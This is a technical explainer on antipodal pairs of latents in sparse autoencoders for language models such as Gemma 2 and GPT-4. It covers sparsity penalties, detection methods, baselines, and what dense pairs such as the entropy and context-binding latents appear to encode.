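Many recent autoencoders don't use an L1 penalty. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the collection of Gemma 2 autoencoders in which Sun and colleagues studied dense pairs, uses JumpReLU and penalises L0, the number of active latents. The Qwen3 autoencoders in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) do the same. L0 lacks a usable gradient, so *Gemma Scope* trained the JumpReLU thresholds with straight-through estimators, which supply an approximate one. TopK autoencoders also limit the number of active latents, whatever their values.

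Under an L0 penalty, every value that differs from the offset needs one active latent, however far away it is, and the value at the offset needs none. For discrete data and a small penalty, the best offset is therefore the most common value. A pair is better if that value lies inside the range, and one latent is enough if it lies at an end.

The table compares the two penalties for the three examples and a fourth variable, which is 0 in 40% of cases and 1, 2 and 3 in 20% each. The L0 columns give the average number of active latents. The offset must be one of the variable's values, at an end of the range for one latent and inside the range for a pair. Each cell uses the best offset allowed.

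| Variable | One latent: L1 | Pair: L1 | One latent: L0 | Pair: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2, equally often | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 (60%); 1, 2, 3, 4 (10% each) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0 (80%); +1, −1 (10% each) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0 (40%); 1, 2, 3 (20% each) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The L1 and L0 penalties agree on the second and third variables. For the first, L1 is clearly lower with a pair, while L0 is the same either way. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* points out that a pair takes up two latents. The second could represent something else, so the dictionary's limited size could break the tie in favour of a single latent. For the fourth, L1 is lower with a pair and L0 is lower with a single latent. The reverse can't happen, because if more than half of the data sit at one end, that end is both the median and the mode, so L0 is also lower with a single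 latent.

For continuous data, L0 gives a much weaker reason to split. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, encoding a value is worthwhile only if its squared distance from the offset is greater than λ. The best offset is roughly the centre of the most crowded interval of half-width √λ. If the variable is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and λ is 0.01, about 8% of values lie within 0.1 of the mean. A pair therefore has a latent active on about 92% of the data, compared with nearly 100% for a single latent measured from the low end. L1 penalises the size of activations, and there the difference is larger: the pair's average activation is about 0.8, compared with about 3 for a single latent measured from −3.

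This complicates one piece of evidence for the median rule. If the offset is at the median, neither latent of a pair can be active on more than half of the data. Dorrell notes that this fits the dense latents described by Sun and colleagues, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. But under an L0 penalty, a latent can be active on more than half of the data. For example, if a variable is −1 in 10% of cases, 0 in 30%, and 1, 2 and 3 in 20% each, the best L0 offset is 0, and the upward latent is active on 60% of the data. The 50% ceiling in autoencoders trained with L0 therefore needs another explanation, such as the variables being roughly symmetric.

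### Precedents in neuroscience and image recognition

Neuroscientists found the same split in the retina. Firing rates can't be negative, and many retinal neurons come in two types. ON cells fire more when the centre of their patch of the image is brighter than its surroundings, and OFF cells fire more when it is darker.

Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, asked whether efficiency alone could produce this arrangement. They optimised 100 model neurons to maximise the information transmitted about small patches of outdoor photographs, minus a penalty proportional to the neurons' firing rates. This penalty has the same form as an L1 penalty. Each neuron applied a linear filter to the patch and passed the result through a response function, which could take almost any increasing shape.

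With realistic noise, the response functions became rectified, much like a ReLU, with thresholds near the mode of each filter's output. The filters separated into ON and OFF types. OFF cells outnumbered ON cells (41 of the 100 were ON) and covered smaller areas, as in the primate retina. Because of the split, the 100 neurons covered only about half as many dimensions of the image.

Two details limit the comparison with antipodal pairs. The ON and OFF cells covered the image separately, with filters of different sizes, so they didn't form exact mirror-image pairs. When Karklin and Simoncelli removed nearly all the noise, the filters became oriented instead of centre-surround, and their response functions rose smoothly. So the result depended on noise as well as on the penalty on firing.

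Not every variable in the brain has ON and OFF cells. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, derived a threshold that resembles the median rule. Their model must represent a variable I exactly with non-negative neurons, and it minimises the neurons' squared activity plus a penalty on squared decoder weights. For a variable with a minimum of 0, a single channel is best when

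P(I = 0) > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

In their simulations, the OFF neurons' range shrank as zeros became more common, and the OFF neurons disappeared at the predicted point.

For a variable that is always 0 or 1, this formula also puts the threshold at one half. Rare large values lower the threshold. If I is 0 in 40% of cases, 1 in 50% and 10 in 10%, the right-hand side is 2.25/10.5, or about 0.21, so a squared penalty favours one channel, while an L1 penalty favours a pair because the median is 1. How often a variable is at its minimum matters in both models, but only L1 puts the threshold at one half for general distributions.

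Similar pairs appear in image-recognition networks that have no sparsity penalty. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016) compares each first-layer filter in AlexNet, an image classifier, with the filter that has the lowest cosine to it. The two were often nearly opposite, while the lowest cosines among random filters were only slightly negative. The paper attributes the pairs to ReLU, which erases a filter's negative responses, so the network has to learn a second, opposite filter if later layers need both signs.

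Their remedy, concatenated ReLU, computes each filter's response x once and outputs both max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). In a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, this let them halve the number of filters and keep the same number of outputs. Parameters fell from 1.4 million to 0.7 million, and average error fell from 10.20% to 9.44%. The opposed pairs also disappeared from the learned filters, which supports the explanation that ReLU had caused them.

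In AlexNet itself, the pairing faded from the first convolutional layer to the fifth, although Shang and colleagues note that the network uses ReLU throughout. Preventing negative values therefore produces a pair only where both directions carry information that the network needs.

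## How are antipodal pairs detected, and how common are they?

Researchers look for antipodal pairs by comparing the directions of all the latents in a dictionary. Pairs are rare overall. In an autoencoder trained on GPT-4, only about 0.1% of latents had a nearly opposite partner. However, most latents that are active on a large share of tokens have one.

### Decoder cosine

The simplest measure uses only decoder directions. For each latent, one computes the cosine between its decoder direction and that of every other latent, and keeps the lowest value. The latent counts as part of an antipodal pair if that value is below a threshold such as −0.9.

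Suppose two latents have opposite components along a common axis, each accounting for a fraction q of its latent's squared length, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other and to the axis. Their cosine is then −q. In this case, a threshold of −0.9 requires at least 90% of each latent's squared length to lie on the common axis, and −0.7 requires at least 70%.

This method counts latents rather than pairs, and the relation may not be mutual, since latent A's most opposed partner may be B while B's is C. To select pairs for its experiments, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses maximum-weight matching, which gives each latent at most one partner and maximizes the total strength of the matches. A matching can include weak pairs, so it still needs a threshold.

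### The antipodality score

Decoder cosine doesn't show whether two latents detect opposite inputs. Their decoder directions could be opposite while their encoder directions are unrelated. Sun and colleagues therefore combine both in an antipodality score. If latent i has encoder direction e_i and decoder direction d_i, its score is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)]

For example, an encoder cosine of −0.96 and a decoder cosine of −0.97 multiply to a score of 0.93. With an encoder cosine of −0.3, the score would be 0.29. Because no cosine exceeds 1 in absolute value, a score above 0.9 requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. A score threshold of 0.9 is therefore stricter than a threshold of −0.9 on the decoder cosine alone.

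Because the score is the product of the encoder and decoder cosines, two near-identical latents, with both cosines close to +1, would score as high as an antipodal pair, with both close to −1. Sun and colleagues point out that such duplicates would be redundant, and they checked for them by finding the encoder cosine and the decoder cosine with the largest absolute value for each latent. The score approached 1 only where both were close to −1. Other dictionaries could contain duplicates, so anyone using the score on them should repeat the check or consider only partners with a negative decoder cosine.

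For some autoencoders, the score gives no information beyond the decoder cosine. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* trained Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Their encoders reuse the decoder directions, so the product of the encoder and decoder cosines is the decoder cosine squared. For example, a cosine of −0.95 gives a score of 0.90.

### What chance would produce

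The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.02. A cosine of −0.9 is 43 standard deviations below zero.

Chance alone would not produce strongly antipodal pairs, even in a large dictionary. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 134 million possible pairs, but if the directions were random, the most opposed pair would have a cosine of only about −0.12. A typical latent's antipodality score would be about 0.007, assuming that its encoder and decoder directions coincide.

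But trained directions aren't random, so this baseline is too easy to beat. In one autoencoder for activation vectors with 2,048 entries, the cosines between the decoder directions of regularly active latents had a variance of 0.002, four times the value for random directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar departure from randomness in a dictionary for DINOv2, a model that processes images. The dictionary's directions started out random and became more aligned with one another during training, with more large cosines than a nearly perpendicular dictionary would have.

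Typical cosines also vary with the autoencoder's settings and the kind of feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared 22 latents from autoencoders for Google's Gemini, each chosen to detect words starting with "a" or with a two-letter prefix such as "ac". Their median cosine was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 64 active at a time, and 0.008 in one of 131,072 with 128 active.

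*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found a related effect in artificial data, where the correct number of active features is known. The average absolute cosine between latents was lowest when the autoencoder's L0 matched that number. When L0 was higher or lower, latents mixed several correlated or anticorrelated features, which made their directions overlap more.

These shifts are too small to produce cosines near −0.9, but crowding could. If the dense latents all lie in a small subspace, some will be nearly opposite by chance. For example, if 100 latents had random directions in 20 dimensions, a typical latent's most opposed partner would have a cosine of about −0.5. In five dimensions, about half of the latents would have a partner with a cosine below −0.9.

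A better baseline uses latents from the same dictionary that have similar density and whose directions lie in the same part of the space. Each latent's highest cosine with any other latent is also a useful control, because random crowding would produce near-duplicates as often as near-opposites. Sun and colleagues checked for duplicates and found near-opposites without near-duplicates, which random crowding doesn't explain.

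### Checking whether both latents are ever active together

Another test counts the tokens on which both latents are active. The two halves of a signed variable should rarely, if ever, be active together. One can compare the count with the number expected if the latents were independent, which is about N × p_A × p_B for N tokens and latents with densities p_A and p_B.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an ICLR 2025 workshop paper, reports that most latents active on more than 10% of tokens have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active at the same time. Two independent latents that are each active on 10% of tokens would both be active on 1% of tokens, so the fact that these pairs never overlap is strong evidence that they are not independent.

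For sparse latents, the same observation can mean very little. The table shows what to expect for two latents of equal density in a sample of 100 million tokens. Sun and colleagues used a sample of this size to measure densities in the autoencoders they trained themselves. The last column gives the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, for latents that are never active together.

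| Density of each latent | Expected tokens with both active, if independent | Phi if never active together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,000,000 | −0.43 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | −0.11 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −0.001 |
| 0.01% | 1 | −0.0001 |

At a density of 0.01%, two independent latents would have no tokens in common in about 37% of samples. A slightly negative phi coefficient is also normal. *MetaSAEs* (2026) computed it for about 209 million pairs of latents in an autoencoder for GPT-2 Large. Roughly 76% of the values were negative, with a median of −0.0005. Most of these pairs can't be halves of a signed variable, so exclusive activity should count as evidence of one only when the expected overlap is large.

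The test also partly repeats the comparison of directions. If two latents' encoder directions are already known to be opposite, finding that the latents never activate together mainly gives information about their constants and thresholds. This finding is more informative when the encoder directions are only roughly opposite, because other components of the activation vector could then activate both latents.

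### Pairs in a whole dictionary

In July 2024, Sharkey (2024), in *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas*, published suggestions from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One was to look for opposing directions in sparse autoencoders. A count soon followed for a TopK autoencoder trained on GPT-4, with 256,000 latents and 256 active at a time:

- 286 latents, or about 0.1%, had another latent with a cosine below −0.9.
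- 1,314 latents, or about 0.5%, had one with a cosine below −0.7.

If each of the 286 latents has a single partner, they form 143 pairs. Replacing every pair with one signed latent would therefore free only 143 of the 256,000 places in the dictionary.

Chance can't explain even the looser count. The length of GPT-4's activation vectors isn't public, but with just 768 entries, as in GPT-2 Small, a cosine of −0.7 between two random directions would be 19 standard deviations below zero. The count doesn't show how often these latents are active or whether their encoder directions are also opposite.

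The result may also depend on k, the number of latents the autoencoder can use at once. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders for GPT-2 Small developed many dense latents when k reached about 256, and especially at 512. They proposed that as k approaches the length of the activation vector, an autoencoder can do well by using the directions of greatest variance on most tokens, instead of using each latent rarely. If dense latents tend to form pairs, a larger k could produce more pairs without any change in the language model. GPT-4's vectors are almost certainly much longer than GPT-2 Small's, so a k of 256 is less likely to have this effect in autoencoders for GPT-4.

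### Pairs among dense latents

Sun and colleagues compared latents' antipodality scores with their densities in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which use JumpReLU and have about 16,000 latents. The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. They were compared with sparse latents from the same dictionary, so a general tendency of trained directions to overlap doesn't explain the difference.

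Dense latents also tended to have high scores in three more autoencoders: a TopK one for layer 11 of GPT-2, a TopK one for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and a JumpReLU one for layer 16 of the same model. The relationship therefore doesn't depend on a single activation function, language model or layer, although both models are small by current standards.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) similarly reported that dense latents typically emerge as nearly antipodal pairs and align with the principal directions of variance in the activation vectors. All three also worked on the paper by Sun and colleagues, so the two results aren't independent.

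The later paper qualifies the second finding. An antipodal pair consistently captured most of the first principal component, the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, with a cosine above 0.75. The other dense latents lay mostly outside the top five components, so chance crowding into these high-variance directions is a less plausible explanation.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that after retraining from a different random starting point, the dense latents covered nearly the same subspace, but the individual latents changed. So two runs could have a similar number of pairs even if the pairs lie along different axes.

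Dense latents were also unusually similar in direction to the offset. Sun and colleagues also found a group of very dense latents with this property. In a pair along the offset, one latent can lengthen this constant vector and the other can shorten it.

The figures for GPT-4 and Gemma are compatible because dense latents make up a small share of a dictionary. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress words starting with a particular letter, and these were 20% of the layer's dense latents. That implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. If just over half of them belong to pairs, at least 53 latents do, or about 0.3% of the dictionary.

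This estimate is probably too high for most layers of the model, since the share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. The GPT-4 dictionary is also about 16 times as wide. If the number of dense latents grows more slowly than the dictionary, as seems likely, the share of latents in pairs will fall with width even if no pairs disappear. Antipodal partners are therefore typical of dense latents but unusual among latents overall. It is unknown whether the 286 GPT-4 latents are dense.

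Antipodal pairs also occur outside language models. Fel and colleagues found them in their DINOv2 dictionary, which has 32,000 directions and uses 8 for each image patch, and interpret each pair as the two ends of one semantic axis. In that autoencoder, every direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, so opposite directions can occur only if such averages lie on opposite sides of the origin. Fel and colleagues warn that clustering or searching a dictionary by cosine may treat the two halves of a pair as unrelated. Using the absolute value of the cosine would avoid this.

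### Why are there so few sparse pairs?

In Dorrell's theory, a rare signed variable should also take up two latents, so the scarcity of sparse pairs needs an explanation. The simplest is that language models have few rare signed variables. Many sparse latents respond to a specific name, topic or phrase, which has no natural opposite. A dictionary in which nearly all rare features are one-sided would have few sparse pairs even if training worked perfectly.

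Alternatively, the autoencoder may represent only one side of a rare signed variable. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports a relevant test on artificial data with 128 signed variables along random directions. With about nine latents active per input, each variable was nonzero roughly 7% of the time, below the 10% threshold for dense latents. Active variables were positive 70% of the time.

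For each side of each variable, the researchers calculated the factor that would best scale the autoencoder's estimate to the true value. The ideal factor is 1, and the table gives the average distance from it. For non-negative autoencoders, they paired the latent that best matched the positive direction with the one that best matched the negative direction.

| Autoencoder | Latents | Error for positive values | Error for negative values |
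|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Gated | 256 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ReLU | 128 | 0.50 | 2.56 |
| ReLU | 256 | 0.43 | 3.09 |

With two latents for each variable, the Gated autoencoder represented both sides accurately, so training can find pairs for variables that are usually neutral. With one latent for each variable, it was much less accurate, especially for the less common negative values. The ReLU autoencoder did poorly even with 256 latents. Whether a pair is usable can therefore depend on both the autoencoder's width and the training method. However, many latents in a large dictionary are active far less often than the 7% in this experiment.

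*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more direct failure. In a toy network that stored pairs of features in nearly opposite directions, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999, an autoencoder learned only one latent for each of two of the pairs. Each latent's decoder direction matched both features up to sign, but its encoder hardly responded to the feature on the negative side. A second, less accurate autoencoder did the same for three pairs. A search for antipodal latents would have missed all of these pairs.

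A cosine threshold may also miss some sparse pairs. A wide dictionary has room for narrow latents, such as one for favourable restaurant reviews and another for unfavourable ones. Both would point partly along a shared restaurant direction and partly in opposite directions along a sentiment axis. If sentiment accounts for a share q of each latent's squared length and the shared topic for the rest, their cosine is 1 − 2q. The two latents are therefore perpendicular when the shares are equal. Their cosine is −0.6 when sentiment's share is 80%, and it reaches −0.9 only when that share is 95%.

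The GPT-4 count limits this explanation somewhat. Relaxing the threshold from −0.9 to −0.7 added 1,028 latents, still only 0.4% of the dictionary. In the restaurant example, a cosine of −0.7 means that sentiment makes up 85% of each direction and shared content the other 15%. If the dictionary contains many hidden pairs, shared content must usually make up more than 15% of their directions.

To uncover such pairs, the shared direction has to be estimated from other latents, such as others about restaurants. Subtracting the average of the pair's own decoder directions from each would make any two distinct vectors exactly opposite. If the two latents are nearly opposite after the separately estimated direction is removed from both, that would be evidence of a common axis that the ordinary cosine had hidden.

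## What do the pairs found in language models encode?

The most closely studied antipodal pairs are dense ones in Gemma 2 2B. Some track position in a text, the model's uncertainty about the next token, the type of word, or which of a text's subjects is under discussion. Only a few of these variables are clearly signed, and most dense latents are still unexplained.

### Do dense pairs come from the network or from training?

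Gao and colleagues often found pairs of opposed latents among the ten densest latents in their autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that training had failed to find a good solution, so the denser latent was active where it shouldn't have been and its partner cancelled the error. If so, the partner doesn't represent anything in the network.

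Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents in general are products of training. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens at layer 25, the last layer, of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed this subspace from the activation vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they trained another after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

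At both widths, autoencoders learned almost no dense latents once the dense subspace was removed, while the control autoencoder still learned many. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents; their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. Their absence suggests that activation vectors vary along the removed directions on a large share of tokens, and that an autoencoder needs dense latents to reconstruct this variation. However, the control matched the number of latents, not their variance, and the dense subspace probably contained more variance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the result depends on the subspace's specific content or only on how much variance it contains.

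The experiment also can't rule out Gao and colleagues' explanation that one latent corrects its partner's errors. Both latents of a pair lie on the same line, so removing the subspace removes them together. Better evidence against the explanation comes from *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, where the two latents in most dense pairs are never active together, as they would have to be for one to cancel the other's errors.

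The experiment also does not show that the language model uses the dense subspace, or that the result holds in earlier layers, where the dense latents span different directions. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, by Deng, Jin and colleagues, provides evidence on both points from layer 12 of the same model. They added a small linear channel alongside the autoencoder that could pass on 24 numbers, positive or negative, with no sparsity constraint. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%.

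Removing the component that the channel had absorbed raised the model's next-token loss by a factor of 7.5, so the model depends heavily on that component. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same directions, raised it by a factor of only 2.8, so small differences in direction can evidently change the effect of a removal considerably.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope autoencoders into six kinds, using one automated test for each.

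| Kind | What it tracks or does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | A subject that differs from text to text | Over 75% of steering flips in the right direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction's length in those directions |
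| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a content word | Score above 0.75 for predicting activity from word class |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine above 0.75 |

The cutoffs are judgement calls, and some latents pass two tests. Latents in early layers mostly track position and word class, those in middle layers track the content of the text, and those in the last layers affect the output.

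At layer 25, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. For example, 98 of the 100 tokens that latent 15287 affects most start with R. The antipodality scores of these latents vary widely, and many have no strongly opposed partner, even though they could conceivably represent a signed variable, such as how likely an R is compared with normal.

### Position in the text

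To find position latents, Sun and colleagues projected the activation vectors from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each onto each dense latent's decoder direction. The projection can be positive or negative, so it measures both sides of a pair's axis. They calculated its rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the beginning of the text. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole context occurred throughout the model.

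The line break is only a proxy for the start of a paragraph. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks into a text, one paragraph latent at layer 5 kept following the real paragraphs. But the threshold of 0.4 is lenient. A correlation of that size accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks, so a latent can pass the test while mostly tracking something else.

Unlike sentiment, position is never negative, but the median rule that Dorrell derived would still give it a pair of latents, one for "later than usual" and the other for "earlier than usual". Gao and colleagues found two latents like this in GPT-2 Small. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly so later in the context, and the next was active on about 35%, increasingly so earlier. Neither was active on the remaining tokens, which make up at least a quarter of the total. Gao and colleagues suspected that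 TopK was suppressing the weaker activations, which would create such a gap around the midpoint if the two latents lie along one axis.

### Uncertainty about the next token

The clearest example of a signed quantity comes from an antipodal pair in layer 25, latents 14325 and 13748. Their combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

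The mechanism depends on the model's last two steps. A normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the activation vector by a multiple of its length, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for every token. Some directions hardly affect these scores directly, although activation vectors can have large components along them. Sun and colleagues use the term "nullspace latents" for latents that point largely along the ten least influential directions. These latents make up 0.4% of the layer's dictionary but 40% of its dense latents.

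A nullspace direction can still affect the token scores, because normalisation divides the activation vector by its length. Suppose a vector has a component of 3 that affects the scores and a component of 4 in a nullspace direction. Its length is 5, so normalisation scales the first component to 0.60, ignoring a constant factor. Raising the nullspace component to 6 reduces this to 0.45, which brings the token scores closer together and raises entropy. Lowering the nullspace component to 2 raises the scaled component to 0.83, which spreads the scores apart and lowers entropy.

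The two directions have opposite effects only because the nullspace component starts at 4. If it started at 0, changes of +2 and −2 would lengthen the vector equally, and both would raise entropy. This kind of entropy variable therefore needs a neutral value away from zero, which the autoencoder's offset can provide.

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting the component along latent 14325's direction to its value in the offset, which neutralises both sides of the pair's axis. Entropy fell, and the change was far larger than for 50 randomly chosen latents. The change was much smaller when they froze the normalisation factor at its original value, so most of the effect came through the vector's length.

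This is good evidence that the model uses the axis to regulate its confidence. Setting the component to a fixed value tests only the two sides combined, so the evidence would be stronger if pushing activations towards one latent raised entropy and pushing them towards the other lowered it. Some nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, though, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these may carry other internal signals.

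### The first principal component

The pair along the first principal component is hard to interpret and fits none of the other five categories. Changing the autoencoder's width or sparsity neither eliminated such latents nor produced many more.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the one that marks the start of a text, have activation vectors far longer than the rest. These outliers can dominate the first principal component. In Gemma 2 2B, that component accounted for 77% of the variance over all tokens in texts of up to 128 tokens, but only 15% when Delisle and Tan excluded special tokens and recalculated the component.

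In Gemma 2 2B, the component was no better than the best random directions at predicting the model's output entropy, how surprising the next token is, how common the current token is, its position, or how much attention the next layer pays to the first token. Replacing the component with its overall average raised the model's loss from 3.004 to 3.188, but replacing it with the average for the same position in the text raised the loss only to 3.007. The loss therefore depends mostly on the component having roughly the right value at each position, and little on how it varies from text to text.

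Of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, only Gemma 2 2B had an autoencoder with two latents closely aligned with the first component. Both latents recurred in every training run. Delisle and Tan measured alignment with a squared cosine, which doesn't show whether the latents point in opposite directions, but the result is what one would expect from the pair that Sun and colleagues found. If it is the same pair, its axis mostly separates a few special tokens from all the others, which makes it closer to a marker than to a quantity that rises and falls with the text. This explanation wouldn't apply if Sun and colleagues had excluded special tokens when they calculated the component, because it could then point in a different direction.

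### Content words and function words

At layer 2, latent 15089 activates on words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, and its partner, latent 13092, activates on proper nouns and function words such as "the", "in" and "a". Sun and colleagues compared dense latents with the word classes of about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a grammatically labelled collection of English texts. The best predictor combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words".

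For many dense latents in early layers, this class gave an AUC of about 0.8. Because both the class and the latent's activity are yes-or-no variables here, the AUC is the average of the share of meaningful words among tokens that activate the latent and the share of other words among tokens that don't. Chance would give 0.5, so 0.8 shows a real relationship, but with many exceptions.

The layer 2 pair doesn't exactly separate content words from function words, because proper nouns are content words but activate latent 13092, like articles. No familiar scale has ordinary content words at one end and both names and articles at the other. The network may be using a quantity that linguists have no word for, or the axis may combine several distinctions.

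### Pairs whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long stretches of text, whereas a latent active on a random 20% of tokens would have runs averaging only 1.25 tokens. Within a pair, the active latent often switches when the text moves to a different topic or entity. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents because the subjects that activate them change from one text to the next. The table shows what three pairs seemed to track in two texts each.

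| Pair | Text | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7541 and 2009 (layer 12) | 1 | Facts about a casino | The search for a buyer |
| | 2 | Healthcare | A press conference |
| 14906 and 14599 (layer 12) | 1 | Descriptions of a game | Teams, winning and losing |
| | 2 | Text and numbers about sunrise | Years and locations |
| 15275 and 11449 (layer 13) | 1 | Children's mental health | Mentions of a podcast |
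| | 2 | Promotions at a restaurant chain | Financial measures |

Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to explain latent 7541 from five passages that activated it. The explanations were specific when the passages came from one text, for example mentioning the band Greta Van Fleet, and vague when they came from different texts, for example listing related items. This is weak evidence on its own, since any five passages from an article about a band are likely to mention the band.

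To test whether these axes affect what the model writes, they ran a steering experiment. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and recorded the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent in the pair was active. The model then wrote three continuations, one unsteered and one steered towards each latent. To steer, they removed the component along the pair's line from the last token's activation vector, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

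The unsteered continuation may already favour one side, so they counted flips, the cases where steering changed the judgement. A flip is correct if the new judgement matches the direction of steering. The share of correct flips was 81.5% for the pair 15275 and 11449, and 76.5% for the pair 14906 and 14599. If steering only disrupted the text at random, about half of the flips between the two sides would be correct. The measure doesn't include how often steering changed the judgement, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a strong effect.

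The judge's answers also depended on where the example phrases came from. For the eleven pairs with the highest flip scores, all in layers 12 to 17, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text as the continuation, and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. For latents 7541 and 2009, the unclear share rose from 4% to 71%.

Part of this increase is expected whatever the latents encode, because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble other phrases from that article more than phrases about healthcare. Running the same test on an axis with a fixed meaning, such as sentiment, would show how large that part is. But if latent 7541 had one obvious meaning in every text, examples from other texts should have helped the judge more than they did.

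### What kind of signed variable has changing poles?

Sun and colleagues suggest that such an axis may work like a register that tracks which subject is currently active. In an article about the sale of a casino, positive values could mark the casino and negative values the sale. In the next article, the same signs could mark something else. The variable would be signed, with two directions and a neutral point, but its sign would label a subject rather than measure an amount. The sign would matter only in comparison with the signs of other tokens in the same text.

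This could explain the steering results. If later layers use the label to find earlier passages with the same sign, changing it at the last token would bring that subject back into the continuation. Sun and colleagues compare the idea to binding mechanisms, which earlier research found language models use to track associations between entities in a text, but they haven't traced such a mechanism for these pairs.

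The axis might instead have a fixed but abstract meaning, such as the difference between a text's main subject and its supporting details. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule this out. In the Othello network, the representation of "my piece" and "your piece" has a fixed meaning, but it would look inconsistent to a researcher who labelled the pieces black and white, because the colours swap roles every turn. Rewriting a text so that its two subjects exchange roles could test for an abstract meaning. If the signs followed the roles instead of the subjects, that would suggest a fixed relation.

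The axis may also be a mixture of many topic features. Suppose it has a component of +0.3 for casinos, −0.2 for business sales, +0.1 for healthcare and −0.4 for press events. The two latents would then separate casinos from sales in one text and healthcare from press events in another, and steering towards one side would favour the subject on that side. This explanation doesn't require a register, and the model wouldn't have to treat the axis as a single variable.

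The results of Deng and colleagues make a mixture plausible. Their 24-dimensional component comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer as two of the pairs in the table. Removing it reduced topic-classification accuracy from 98.7% to chance on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A component with so few dimensions can't give every possible topic its own axis. Steering along random lines in the same subspace would test whether the axes chosen by the autoencoder are special. If random lines produced as many correct flips as the pairs do, they would not be.

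### Unexplained latents and misaligned axes

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and their interpretations come mainly from one language model, with one dictionary size and sparsity level per layer. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy sums of sparse features. For example, 300 unrelated features, each present on 0.05% of tokens, could together make a latent active on 15% of tokens, even though none of the features is dense.

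Even dense latents with a plausible interpretation may span the right subspace without pointing along the variables that the network uses. Sun and colleagues give the sentence and paragraph latents as a possible example, since many correlate with both sentence and paragraph distance and could combine the two.

Sparsity does little to prevent this when variables are dense. Suppose two independent variables have perpendicular directions, and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If each variable has its own antipodal pair, the average L1 norm of the code is 1.0. If the two pairs instead lie along the diagonals between the true directions, the average is about 0.94. Either way, two latents are active on nearly every token. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the wrong axes. It would favour the true axes if the two variables were rarely both away from zero.

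Delisle and Tan prove that a TopK autoencoder can misrepresent even a single signed variable. For example, it can use two antipodal pairs whose axes are tilted 60 degrees to either side of the variable's true direction. When the variable is 3, one latent from each pair takes the value 3. Their contributions along the true direction add to 3 and their sideways contributions cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. The total activation is 6, whereas an aligned pair would need only 3, but TopK does not penalize total activation.

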